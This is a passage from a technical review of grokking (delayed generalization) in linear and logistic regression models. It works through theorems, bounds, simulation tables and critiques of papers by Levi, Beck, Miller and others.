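*To Grok Grokking* proves that the test loss can fall long after the training loss does. The delay runs from the last step at which the training loss is above a chosen level to the first step at which the test loss falls to that level or a higher one. It can be made as long as desired by making the weight decay small enough. The theorem doesn't involve accuracy, so the way accuracy is defined can't cause this delay.

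Classifying by the sign of the output doesn't require choosing a tolerance, because zero is the boundary between the classes. In the logistic model of Beck and colleagues, test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the bias to the length of the weight vector. Doubling the bias and all the weights changes the loss but not the classifications. The test loss can even rise while accuracy improves, so accuracy is not simply a function of the loss. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the simple link between accuracy and loss in their own model is a peculiarity of that model.

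When sign accuracy rises late, the boundary has moved so that more test points are on the correct side. This is a change in the model, though it can be gradual. In Gning and Dohmatob's setup, test accuracy is a smooth function of the useful feature's weight divided by the length of the vector of irrelevant weights. Accuracy is 84% when this ratio is 1 and 95% when it is about 1.64.

In some models the error itself drops suddenly. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that at first uses only one direction of its input. With sparse data, its training error levels off while its test error stays considerably higher, and then both fall abruptly when the network begins to use a second direction. The network never memorizes its training sample. The paper suggests that the word grokking may cover several distinct phenomena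 that look alike. Lyu and colleagues prove that a sharp transition occurs in a broad class of deep networks with large starting weights and small weight decay. These networks switch from one kind of predictor to another, so the jump in accuracy reflects a change in the model.

The artifact claim also does not carry over to modular arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes how Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered trained networks and found that they add numbers using trigonometric identities. The circuit for this grows gradually during the plateau. Test accuracy jumps when the circuit is complete, and the network then sheds the parts that had memorized the training examples. The accuracy curve therefore reflects a real change in the network but makes it look more sudden than it is.

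*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that a surprising jump is a reason to look for measures that track the underlying steady improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises checking whether a jump in a thresholded measure comes with a change in the internal mechanism. This check is easy in the linear regression model, because the test loss, which falls smoothly, measures how far the student's weights are from the teacher's.

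## Are weight decay and large initial weights needed?

Without weight decay, linear regression shows a long delay only when the examples slightly outnumber the features. When the features outnumber the examples, weight decay can also produce a delay. It shrinks the weights that plain gradient descent never changes, so if those weights start large, the test loss can fall long after the training loss. This delay depends on the weight decay and the starting weights as well as on the data.

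### Two parts of the weights, two speeds

*To Grok Grokking* analyzes a linear student with d features and n examples, where d is larger than n. The features can come from any fixed transformation of the input. A linear teacher with weights T labels the examples without noise. Each of the student's weights S starts as an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance v. Gradient descent then minimizes

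$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (S\cdot x_i - T\cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert S\rVert^2,$$

so each step replaces S with

$$S - \eta\,\Sigma(S-T) - \eta\lambda S.$$

The first term is half the average squared error, so its gradient reduces an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν by a fraction ην per step, instead of 2ην as before.

The student's weights split into a spanned part, in the n or fewer directions that the training inputs cover, and an unspanned part, which has no effect on predictions for the training set. In the spanned part, the distance to the final value shrinks by a factor of 1 − ην − ηλ per step. In the unspanned part, Σ contributes nothing, which leaves only the weight decay:

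$$S_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\, S_\perp(0).$$

The labels and the teacher don't appear in this formula, so the slow phase only removes random starting weights that were making predictions on new inputs worse. The student learns nothing more about the rule during this phase.

### A teacher that always answers zero

The simplest version of the proof uses a teacher that labels every input zero. Let ν_min be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, ℓ the average squared length of the training inputs, and μ the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance. The training loss has an upper bound and the test loss a lower bound:

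$$L_{\text{train}}(t) \le \frac{\ell}{2}(1-\eta\nu_{\min}-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\lVert S(0)\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{test}}(t) \ge \mu\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\frac{(d-n)v}{2}.$$

The first bound holds because the training loss depends only on the spanned part, and the slowest component of that part is multiplied by 1 − ην_min − ηλ at each step. The second bound holds because the test loss is at least μ times the squared length of S, and S is at least as long as its unspanned part. The unspanned part starts with at least d − n independent random components, so its initial squared length is typically about (d − n)v. The chance that it is less than (d − n)v/2 is at most 2e^(−(d−n)/32), which is about one in a trillion for d − n = 900.

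With a small enough step size, each step also multiplies the length of S by at most 1 − ηλ, so the test loss eventually goes to zero. The training examples contribute almost nothing to this late drop. A student with no training data would reach a low test loss at nearly the same time, because weight decay alone pulls it towards the right answer.

### The general theorem

For any other linear teacher, the student converges to the ridge solution, the weights that minimize the loss with its penalty. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε. Let t₂ be the first step at which the test loss is at most c, where c is at least ε. If no input has a squared length above b², then with high probability

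$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln\left(6b^2\lVert S(0)\rVert^2/\varepsilon\right)}{2\eta\,\nu_{\min}}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(d-n)v/2}{\left(\sqrt{c/\mu}+\lVert T\rVert\right)^2}.$$

Weight decay appears only in the bound on t₂, which is why shrinking λ can lengthen the delay without limit. The theorem has three main conditions, each up to a constant factor:

- The number of examples n must be at least (b²‖T‖²/ε)² log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This ensures that the ridge solution generalizes.
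- The number of surplus features d − n must be at least the largest of log(1/δ), ‖T‖²/v and c/(μv). The student's starting weights are then long compared with the teacher's, and the test loss starts above c.
- The weight decay λ must be at most the smaller of ε/‖T‖² and √(ℓε)/‖T‖. Otherwise the penalty could keep the training loss above ε.

The sample-size condition comes from a standard argument about simple classes of models. The teacher's weights fit the training set perfectly, so the ridge solution, which penalizes both training error and length, is never longer than T. With a large enough random sample, it is unlikely that any linear model with weights that short fits the sample well but does badly on new inputs.

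The bound on t₂ is true, but its denominator, 4ηλ, is twice as large as necessary, so it guarantees only half the delay that the same argument can be used to prove. Each step multiplies the unspanned weights by 1 − ηλ and their squared length by (1 − ηλ)², which is close to e^(−2ηλ). Reducing the squared length by a factor of A therefore takes about ln(A)/(2ηλ) steps. The proof uses the inequality −ln(1 − ηλ) ≤ 2ηλ, although the left side is close to ηλ when ηλ is small. For its experiments, *To Grok Grokking* uses a denominator of 2.02ηλ instead, which is valid when ηλ is at most 0.01.

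### The default experiment

The main experiments use 100 examples and 1,000 independent normal features, each with variance 1/1,000. The teacher's weights have length 1, the starting variance v is 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, and both loss thresholds are 0.01. For features of this kind, the bounds simplify to

$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln(14dv/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\,\nu_{\min}}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(d-n)v}{8d\varepsilon}.$$

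The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 0.0047 by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The first logarithm is ln(1,400,000) ≈ 14.15, so the training loss must be below 0.01 by about step 1,510. The second is ln(11.25) ≈ 2.42, so the test loss can't reach 0.01 before about step 11,980.

These bounds understate the delay. Under the exact dynamics, with a typical training set and typical starting weights, the training loss reaches 0.01 at about step 210 and the test loss at about step 23,000. The ratio is about 110, while the bounds guarantee only that it is at least 8. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of weight decay.

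| Weight decay λ | Training loss reaches 0.01 (step) | Test loss reaches 0.01 (step) | Lower bound for test loss (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 190 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 0.0001 | 210 | 23,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.00001 | 215 | 230,000 | 120,000 |
| 0 | 215 | never | none |

In the last row, the test loss levels off at about 0.9. *To Grok Grokking* measures the same dependence on weight decay, with t₂ proportional to 1/λ. According to its abstract, tuning can amplify or eliminate grokking, and in this model raising λ to a hundred times the default nearly eliminates it.

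The other measured effects follow the formulas. Using fewer examples lengthens the delay, mainly because the student fits them sooner. Halving the sample to 50 lowers the bound on t₁ from 1,510 to about 590 steps but raises the bound on t₂ by only about 270. Adding features has little effect on either time. A larger starting variance v increases both, but only logarithmically. Multiplying v by 100 adds about 490 steps to the bound on t₁ and about 22,800 to the bound on t₂.

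*To Grok Grokking* also found the pattern with random non-linear features, though one type of feature needed careful tuning. The theorem does not cover label noise, but noise barely changed the delay in the paper's experiments. By contrast, in regression just below r = 1, tiny errors in the labels can prevent late success. Noise probably has less effect when features far outnumber examples because no nonzero eigenvalue is then close to zero. With isotropic features and very weak decay, noise of variance σ² adds only about σ²/(r − 1) to the final test loss, or about 0.02σ² at r = 50.

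### Passing the test by forgetting

The default threshold of 0.01 is easy to pass. The teacher's weights have length 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a student that predicts zero for every input has a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The simplified bounds in the appendix are derived under the same condition, that the threshold ε exceeds this student's loss, ‖T‖²/d.

With 100 examples and 1,000 features, the student learns about a tenth of the squared length of the teacher's weights. Its test loss falls from 0.9 to about 0.0009, mostly because training removes its bad initial weights. The loss curve has the shape of grokking, but the final student explains only about 10% of the variance in the labels, which is slightly better than always predicting zero.

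This experiment has 100 examples, too few for the theorem to apply. With the constants in the proof, a threshold of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the sample-size condition requires at least 200 million examples and even more features.

Meeting the condition would not help for isotropic features either, because predicting zero would then also meet the theorem's standard for good generalization. If the squared length of an input is at most b², each feature has variance at most b²/d, so the zero predictor's test loss is at most b²‖T‖²/d. The theorem requires d to exceed n, and n to exceed a large multiple of (b²‖T‖²/ε)². Together, these bounds put the zero predictor's test loss below ε.

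Features with unequal variances can make the result more meaningful. Suppose one strong feature determines the label, and thousands of weak features together have the same total variance as the strong one. The student would then have to learn the strong feature to pass, because predicting zero would leave a large error. But it would learn that feature early, because the training inputs vary a lot along it. The late improvement would again come from shrinking the starting weights on the weak features.

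### Starting the unspanned weights at zero

If the unspanned part starts at zero, it stays there, with or without weight decay. In the default experiment, starting only that part at zero brings the test loss to 0.01 at about step 135, before the training loss gets there at about step 210. The delay therefore disappears without any change to the data.

In its discussion, *To Grok Grokking* attributes the long delay before generalization to the time weight decay needs to undo a poor choice of starting weights. With very small weight decay, the student eventually reaches the smallest-norm weights that fit the training set. Gradient descent without weight decay reaches the same weights directly if it starts from zero.

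The student's default starting weights are unusually large, about 32 times as long as the teacher's. If their standard deviation were below about 0.1 instead of 1, the test loss would already be below 0.01 before training began. If the teacher's weights were as long as the student's starting weights, the test loss would never fall that low. It would settle near 0.9, because the student would lose the part of its own weights outside the span of the training data but would not learn the teacher's.

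If the examples span every direction, there is no unspanned part, and this source of delay disappears whatever the starting weights. But the delay requires nonzero starting weights and weak but nonzero weight decay as well as too few examples, so it does not show that the data distribution alone can cause late generalization.

### Weight decay when student and teacher have the same scale

Levi and colleagues also add weight decay to their model, in which the student's starting weights and the teacher's weights have the same typical length. With h = λ/2, they find

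$$L_{\text{test}}(t) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-4\eta(\nu+h)t} + \left(\frac{\nu e^{-2\eta(\nu+h)t}+h}{\nu+h}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average is over the eigenvalues ν of the training covariance. The training loss has an extra factor ν inside the average. The first term is the error left over from the student's starting weights, and the second is what the student has not yet learned about the teacher.

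When r > 1, the first term decays like e^(−2ηλt) in the unspanned directions, but the second stays at 1. For small λ, the test loss levels off where it would without weight decay, then falls to about half that value over a time of order 1/(ηλ). At r = 1.5, it falls from about a third to about a sixth. The improvement comes late, but the student still generalizes badly.

Levi and colleagues write that the late behaviour is the same above r = 1 as below it. That can't be right, because their formula for the final test loss below r = 1 has (1 − r)³ in the denominator and would give a negative loss for r > 1.

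Below r = 1, the student can learn every direction without weight decay, and adding it mostly does harm. The penalty pulls the student away from the teacher's weights, so neither loss falls to zero. For small λ, the formula above gives final values of

$$L_{\text{train}} \to \frac{\lambda^2}{8(1-r)}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \to \frac{\lambda^2}{8(1-r)^3}.$$

The first version of the paper gives both values as twice as large. Either way, the final test loss is 1/(1 − r)² times the final training loss, which is 100 times at r = 0.9.

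At r = 0.9, with the earlier step size of 0.01 and tolerance of 0.001, a weight decay of λ = 0.001 moves the step at which test accuracy reaches 95% from about 22,900 to about 27,500. Training accuracy still reaches 95% at about step 2,400, so the delay grows. Above λ ≈ 0.0016, test accuracy never reaches 95%. With λ = 0.01, training accuracy ends near 100% and test accuracy near 38%. By contrast, weight decay nearly removes the delay when features far outnumber examples, which they don't here.

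The starting weights also matter less below r = 1. Levi and colleagues point out that multiplying the student's starting weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect as changing the tolerance. The table shows the effect at r = 0.9 without weight decay.

| Starting weights | Training accuracy reaches 95% (step) | Test accuracy reaches 95% (step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
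| Zero | 1,600 | 18,600 | 12 |
| Same scale as the teacher's | 2,400 | 22,900 | 9.5 |
| Ten times the teacher's | 14,300 | 50,600 | 3.5 |

Grokking in regression with r just below 1 requires neither large initial weights nor weight decay, since a student that starts from zero still generalizes late. Larger initial weights make the delay longer in steps but shorter relative to the training time.

### Is falling complexity the cause?

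Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, propose a more general explanation that applies to any training process that penalizes both error and complexity. If complex solutions that fit the training data are easier to reach than simple ones, the model finds a complex one first. The complexity penalty then slowly moves it towards a simple one, and test performance improves. The argument assumes that simpler solutions generalize better on the task.

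In their tiny linear example, the student is given two numbers x and has to predict the sign of 0.3x. Its features are x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x is needed. It trains by regression with weight decay, and the sign of its output gives the class. The starting weights are 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each of the other three features. Test accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000, and close to it by about epoch 2,000, though it did not always reach 100%.

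Miller and colleagues found that the delay shrank to about zero as they moved the starting weight from the three distracting features to the useful one. Without weight decay, the student had not grokked after 1,000,000 epochs. They take this as evidence that some form of regularization is necessary in this setting.

That conclusion is correct, but the linear algebra already guarantees it, so running for a million epochs adds no information. Two examples can span at most two of the four feature directions, so at least two directions keep their starting weights unless a penalty shrinks them. The result shows that something has to remove bad weights in the directions the examples don't span, which is the mechanism in *To Grok Grokking*. It doesn't show that complexity itself controls generalization.

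They also report grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a similarity function called a kernel. One model classified numbers as positive or negative, and another computed the parity of three bits mixed with 37 irrelevant random inputs. Both grokked only when the training objective included a complexity term. They also tried three starting points for fitting a noisy sine wave, and only the one with low error and high complexity led to grokking.

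These experiments are good evidence that grokking doesn't require a neural network. They are weaker evidence about models with fixed features, because training adjusts the kernel itself. In the parity task, for example, the model gradually learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs, which is a simple kind of feature learning. The evidence on complexity is mixed, since Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship between their complexity term and grokking in the two classification tasks. They suspect the measure is at fault, because it changes with the kernel settings as well as with the fit.

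Linear regression allows a direct test of the complexity explanation. We can measure complexity by the squared length of the weights, as Miller and colleagues do in their linear example. At r = 0.9, a student that starts from zero and trains without weight decay reaches 95% test accuracy 17,000 steps after it reaches 95% training accuracy. Its complexity rises throughout training, as its weights grow from zero to the length of the teacher's.

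Weight decay can also make generalization worse. Suppose features outnumber examples and the student's unspanned weights happen to start equal to the teacher's. Once the student fits the training set, it generalizes almost perfectly. Weight decay then shrinks the unspanned weights towards zero, so complexity falls and the test loss rises. Shrinking these weights helps only if it brings them closer to the teacher's. The assumption that simpler solutions generalize better guarantees this, so the explanation depends mostly on that assumption.

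Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Levi and colleagues' results show grokking doesn't always need a complexity penalty, and they present their own mechanism as one of several routes to it. But they also cite those results as support for the idea that simple solutions are hard to reach at first. The zero-start student contradicts that reading, because it starts with the simplest possible weights and generalizes late only because the training examples vary so little in some directions.

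## Why does logistic regression generalize late when the data are almost separable?

Logistic regression can generalize late without weight decay, large starting weights or an error tolerance. Beck and colleagues showed this for data with one informative feature and many noisy ones. Gradient descent first fits the training set largely through the noise and only later relies on the informative feature. This change takes longest when the noise features alone can almost separate the training classes.

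### One informative feature and many noisy ones

Each example has d + 1 features. The first equals +μ in one class and −μ in the other, so it determines the label. The other d features are normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_B and no relation to the label. The model is a weighted sum of the features with no bias term, and gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss.

Two changes of variables make this problem simpler. First, multiply every example's features by its label. A correct output is now always positive, the first feature equals μ in every example, and the noise has the same distribution as before because it is symmetric. Then divide all the features by μ. The first feature is now always 1, so its weight acts as a bias b. What remains is a set of n points in d dimensions, all with the same label, and a model

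$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

whose output should be positive everywhere. The coordinates of the points have standard deviation σ = σ_B/μ, which is the inverse of the signal strength s. Beck and colleagues give every point the label −1, which only flips the signs. The rescaling multiplies the effective step size by μ² but leaves the path of training unchanged.

In this form, b measures how much the model relies on the informative feature, and w measures how much it relies on the noise. For a new point, w·x is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

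$$\text{test accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Perfect generalization requires b to become infinitely large compared with ‖w‖. The boundary then moves off to infinity and leaves every possible point on the same side.

### When can the noise alone separate the classes?

A set of points is separable from the origin if some w satisfies w·x_i > 0 for every point, which means that all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The original two classes are always separable in the ordinary sense, because the informative feature separates them. Separability from the origin is a stronger condition, under which a linear classifier could classify the training examples correctly using the noise features alone.

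For random points from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin, Beck and colleagues take the probability of this from Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*:

$$P(\text{separable}) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The formula comes from counting combinations of signs. By symmetry, each point is as likely to appear at −x_i as at x_i, so all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely. Each point defines a plane of weight vectors w with w·x_i = 0. The n planes cut the space of possible w into regions, and each region corresponds to one combination of signs that makes the set separable. With 4 points in 2 dimensions, four lines through the origin cut the plane into 8 regions, so 8 of the 16 combinations are separable and the probability is 1/2. The formula gives the same value, (1 + 3)/8.

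The same sum is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, this probability is exactly 1/2 for every d. The share of heads gets closer to one half as the number of tosses grows, so for large training sets the probability rises sharply from almost 0 to almost 1 as r passes 1/2. At r = 0.48, about 21% of training sets with 400 examples are separable from the origin, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with 40,000 examples.

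The critical value is below the regression threshold of r = 1 because a classifier only has to match the signs of the labels.

### Why does the outcome change at r = 1/2?

When outputs are large and positive, the logistic loss is close to the exponential loss, which splits into two factors:

$$L(w,b) \approx e^{-b}\,G(w), \qquad G(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-w\cdot x_i}.$$

The factor e^(−b) appears in the gradients for both w and b, so it slows both equally as b grows. The weights still follow the path they would take if there were no bias and gradient descent minimized G. Meanwhile, b always increases.

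If the training set is not separable from the origin, every direction of w has at least one point on its wrong side. That point's term in G grows exponentially with ‖w‖, so G has its minimum at a finite weight vector, and w converges to it. The bias b keeps growing like the logarithm of time, so b/‖w‖ goes to infinity and test accuracy goes to 100%.

If the training set is separable from the origin, G can always fall further as w gets longer, so w and b both grow without limit. By the maximum-margin theorem, the direction of (w, b) approaches that of the pair that minimizes ‖w‖² + b² subject to w·x_i + b ≥ 1 for every point. Let M be the margin from the origin, which is the largest possible distance between the nearest training point and a plane through the origin with all the points on one side. For a given b between 0 and 1, the shortest allowed w has length (1 − b)/M. Minimizing (1 − b)²/M²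 + b² then gives b/‖w‖ = 1/M, so test accuracy approaches Φ(1/(σM)), which is below 100%.

The model therefore reaches perfect generalization if and only if the training set is not separable from the origin. If the set is separable, how far accuracy falls short depends on the noise. With σ = 5, a standard formula for the margin of large random sets gives a limiting accuracy of about 95% at r = 0.52 and 63% at r = 0.6. With σ = 1, the limit at r = 0.6 is indistinguishable from 100%.

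Just below r = 1/2, w converges to a finite vector, but a very long one. At the minimum of G, the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i}\,x_i = 0.$$

Each point pulls w in its own direction, with a strength that falls exponentially as w·x_i increases. In an almost separable set, some direction leaves only a few points on the wrong side, all close to the boundary. To balance the other points, these few must pull much harder per unit of distance, which requires a long w. Beck and colleagues prove that the limiting length of w goes to infinity as r approaches 1/2 from below.

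### Two training points are enough

Beck and colleagues reproduce this behaviour in one dimension with two training points. In the sign convention used here, one is at σ and the other at −σ(1 − 2r). The parameter r no longer counts anything, but it moves the second point so that the pair imitates the full problem. Below r = 1/2 the points are on opposite sides of the origin, so the set is not separable from it. Above r = 1/2 they are on the same side. (The paper's discussion of this model swaps "separable" and "inseparable" in places, but its summary table has them the right way round.)

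Let v = σw, the weight measured relative to the noise. The pulls of the two points balance when

$$e^{-v} = (1-2r)\,e^{(1-2r)v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_\infty = \frac{\log\left(\frac{1}{1-2r}\right)}{2(1-r)}.$$

The limiting weight is about 1.3 at r = 0.4 and 3.8 at r = 0.49. It grows without bound as r approaches 1/2, but only logarithmically.

A moderately large weight v is enough to cause a long delay because the bias b grows slowly. For 95% test accuracy, b must reach 1.645 times v. Since b grows like the logarithm of time, the time needed grows exponentially with v. If v is already at its limit, the delay near the threshold grows roughly like (1 − 2r)^(−1.645).

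Being close to r = 1/2 isn't sufficient, because v also has to grow much faster than b at the start. The gradient-flow equations are

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2e^{-b}}{2}\left(e^{-v}-(1-2r)e^{(1-2r)v}\right), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{\eta e^{-b}}{2}\left(e^{-v}+e^{(1-2r)v}\right).$$

Noise multiplies the speed of v by σ² and leaves the equation for b unchanged. If both start at zero, the ratio b/v begins at 1/(σ²r) and then only rises. With σ = 1, the ratio is at least 2 for every r up to 1/2, so test accuracy never falls below 97.7% once training begins, and there is no delay even at the critical point. With σ = 5 and r = 0.49, the ratio starts at 0.08, so test accuracy starts at 53%.

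The table shows how long the two-point model takes to reach 95% test accuracy when it starts from zero with η = 0.01. The model classifies both training points correctly within 40 steps in every case with a number in the last three columns.

| r | Limiting weight v | Steps, σ = 1 | Steps, σ = 5 | Steps, unlimited noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | 1 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
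| 0.499 | 6.2 | 1 | 900,000 | 5.3 million |
| 0.5 | infinite | 1 | 1.4 million | never |

With σ = 5, the delay stays finite even at r = 0.5, because b overtakes v while v is still growing. Beck and colleagues conclude that the delay can grow without limit only if r approaches 0.5 and the noise also grows without limit.

In the full model, test accuracy also depends on how fast b grows relative to ‖w‖. After one small gradient step from zero, b/(σ‖w‖) is about 1/(σ²√r) for a large training set. Near r = 1/2, this ratio gives a test accuracy of about 92% when σ = 1 but only 52% when σ = 5.

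These delays occur with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and starting weights of zero. At σ = 5, lowering r from 0.49 to 0.4 cuts the delay in the two-point model from 92,000 steps to about 1,000. In the full problem, the same change in r requires only about 22% more training examples.

### What the simulations found

In their main simulations, Beck and colleagues used 40,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples, σ = 5 and η = 0.01. The bias started at zero and the weight vector started with length 0.1. They saw a substantial delay only when r was just below 1/2. For r below 1/2, the weights levelled off as predicted. For r above 1/2, the weights kept growing and test accuracy stayed below 100%.

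In smaller runs, with 400 examples and averages over 100 random training sets, the delay between reaching 90% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy grew steeply near r = 1/2. By Wendel's formula, about a third of training sets this size are separable from the origin at r = 0.49, so the averages closest to the threshold probably mix results from separable and inseparable sets.

The test loss first rose and then fell, as in the original modular-division run and unlike in linear regression. The early growth of w causes the rise. An untrained model that outputs zero has a logistic loss of log 2, about 0.69. If w grows until σ‖w‖ = 3.8 while b is still near zero, the model gets about half of all new points wrong, many of them with high confidence, and its average loss is about 1.7. The loss falls again once b catches up. Above r = 1/2, b never grows large enough relative to w, and the test loss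 eventually grows without limit. Beck and colleagues found that changing the initial length of w can also alter whether the loss rises first.

At r = 0.48, stronger noise made the delay more visible, but only up to a point. The two-point model predicts this, since extra noise can't make the delay any more visible once w reaches its limit almost immediately.

Adam removes the need for strong noise. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so at first every weight moves by roughly the same amount. Because w has d components and the bias b is a single number, ‖w‖ initially grows about √d times as fast as b. Beck and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, but it is consistent with their Adam run at r = 0.495, which had 1,980 noise features and σ = 1. A b/‖w‖ ratio of 1/√1,980 gives an early test accuracy of about 51%, close to the flat 50% they observed.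 Gradient descent from zero would start at about 92% on the same data.

Adam also changes where training ends up when the set is separable. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), the preprint of the paper that proved the maximum-margin theorem, notes that the theorem is specific to gradient descent, so the limiting accuracy Φ(1/(σM)) doesn't apply to Adam.

### How much depends on the idealized data?

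The noise doesn't have to be normal or equally strong in all directions. Wendel's formula holds for any symmetric distribution whose points avoid special alignments, such as three points in one plane through the origin when d = 3. If the two classes are equally common and the noise is independent of the label, multiplying the noise by the label makes it symmetric. Beck and colleagues found delays both for noise with very unequal variances and for noise with two separate peaks, each at r = 0.45 with 400 examples. Unequal variances stretch the space along some directions, which can change the length of the delay but never whether a set is separable from the origin.

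The results are more sensitive to changes in the informative feature. If it varies enough within each class, the model no longer reaches perfect test accuracy. Beck and colleagues tested this with r = 0.4, μ = 0.2 and σ_B = 1. A standard deviation of 0.01 along the informative axis made almost no difference, but with 0.05 or 0.1 the limiting accuracy was below 100% and the test loss eventually diverged.

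Some of these errors are unavoidable because the classes now overlap. The rest arise because the informative feature now varies across training points, so some points are closer to the boundary than others. A little weight on the noise can increase the margin of these closer points, so the maximum-margin solution still relies partly on noise, however long training runs. Late improvement can still occur near r = 1/2, but the final accuracy is lower.

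Beck and colleagues also changed the one-label version so that 1% or 5% of the points had the opposite label, depending on their first coordinate. At r = 0.48, test accuracy still rose late and test loss still rose before falling, but generalization was no longer perfect. The delay therefore does not depend on a feature that determines the label with no variation, although the proof of perfect late generalization does.

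### Classifiers that reach exactly zero test error

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) solves two other linear classifiers. Both train with squared loss, and in both a gap separates the class distributions. The boundary can therefore reach zero test error in finite time, which is impossible with the unbounded normal noise above.

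In the first model, inputs are single numbers. The positive class starts at a distance g from zero and becomes exponentially rarer further out. The negative class is its mirror image. The weight is fixed at 1, so the only trainable parameter is the position of the boundary. This position converges exponentially to m, the average of all the training inputs. The test error reaches zero only if |m| < g.

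In the second model, each class fills a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, and the boundary must pass through the origin. Žunkovič and Ilievski describe the arrival at zero test error as a phase transition in training time, with a critical exponent ν:

$$E_{\text{test}} \propto (t_0-t)^{\nu},$$

where t₀ is the moment the error vanishes. They found these values:

| Data near the edge of each class | Critical exponent ν |
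|---|---|
| One-dimensional exponential | 1 |
| Uniform in a D-dimensional ball | (D + 1)/2 |
| Ball with density growing like (distance from edge)^(−ξ), 0 < ξ < 1 | (D + 1 − 2ξ)/2 |

The exponents follow from geometry. Just before t₀, the boundary cuts a thin cap off the ball. A cap of height h is about √h wide in each of the other D − 1 directions, so its volume is proportional to h × h^((D−1)/2) = h^((D+1)/2). The height shrinks at a nearly constant rate, so the volume is roughly proportional to (t₀ − t)^((D+1)/2). Extra density near the edge puts more test points in the cap and lowers the exponent.

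These exponents describe how the error vanishes, but they don't imply a delay. The exponent is the same whether the model fitted its training set just before the boundary crossed the edge of a class or long before. Žunkovič and Ilievski acknowledge that typical training sets from their distributions do not show grokking, so they moved the training points away from the boundary to produce it.

In their one-dimensional example, each class has 10 training points, g = 1, m = 0.7 and the boundary starts at 21. Test error reaches zero at time log(20.3/0.3) ≈ 4.2. If the nearest positive training point is at a typical distance of 0.1 from the edge of its class, training error reaches zero at about 3.9. Moving all the training points outward by 5 reduces the training time to about 1.3 and leaves the test time unchanged. Test error then takes about three times as long as training error to reach zero,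 which is still a modest delay. Random sampling would produce such a training set only very rarely, so in practice this is a distribution shift between training and test data.

Žunkovič and Ilievski also trained linear classifiers on fixed random features of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. They fitted exponents between 0.72 and 0.86. They estimated the dimension and edge density of the features separately, and the ball formula matched reasonably well in two of three cases. But their estimates of ξ were all above 1, outside the range for which they derived the formula. Any plateaus in test error were short. When they also trained the features, grokking became pronounced and typical, so the linear part explains little of the delay in that task.

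### Does grokking generally occur near a critical point?

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points, where the long-term outcome of training changes from overfitting to generalization. They compare grokking to critical slowing down in physics, in which a system near a phase transition takes a very long time to settle. The transition is at r = 1/2 in their model and at r = 1 in linear regression.

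The regression case is less similar than they suggest. They describe its delay as diverging logarithmically, but the formula also has (1 − √r)² in the denominator, which affects the delay much more than the logarithm does. The mechanisms also differ, because the regression model has no slowly growing bias that must overtake a large weight vector.

Beck and colleagues speculate that different cases of grokking might fall into universality classes, groups of systems that share the same critical exponents. The two-point model gives little support for this. With strong noise, its delay grows roughly like (1 − 2r)^(−1.28) for a target of 90% test accuracy and like (1 − 2r)^(−2.33) for 99%. The exponent therefore depends on the experimenter's accuracy target, whereas a physical critical exponent is a property of the system.

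There is better evidence for a critical amount of data in modular arithmetic. Beck and colleagues point out that the original transformers generalized only when the training fraction was above some value, and that the delay was long near that value. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites a related analysis of networks, in which models memorize below a critical data size and generalize above it.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used methods from statistical physics to test whether grokking is a phase transition. They trained small transformers on addition modulo many different primes and measured how strongly the networks' internal activity was concentrated in its five leading directions. In a phase transition, the change should sharpen as the system grows, and curves for different sizes should cross at a common point. The curves crossed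 at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first set of experiments and 0.42 in a finer one with primes up to 397. Fluctuations between runs also kept growing as the prime increased, which is evidence against a gradual change.

This is good evidence for a transition in what the networks have learned by the end of training, but Bi and colleagues did not test whether the transition causes the delay. Their runs also stopped at 40,000 steps. If delays become very long near the threshold, some networks that seemed unable to generalize may only have needed more time, and the true threshold would then be lower.

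Being near a critical point does not guarantee a delay. In the two-point model with σ = 1, gradient descent generalizes immediately even at r = 1/2. Nor does a long delay require r to be near an interpolation threshold:

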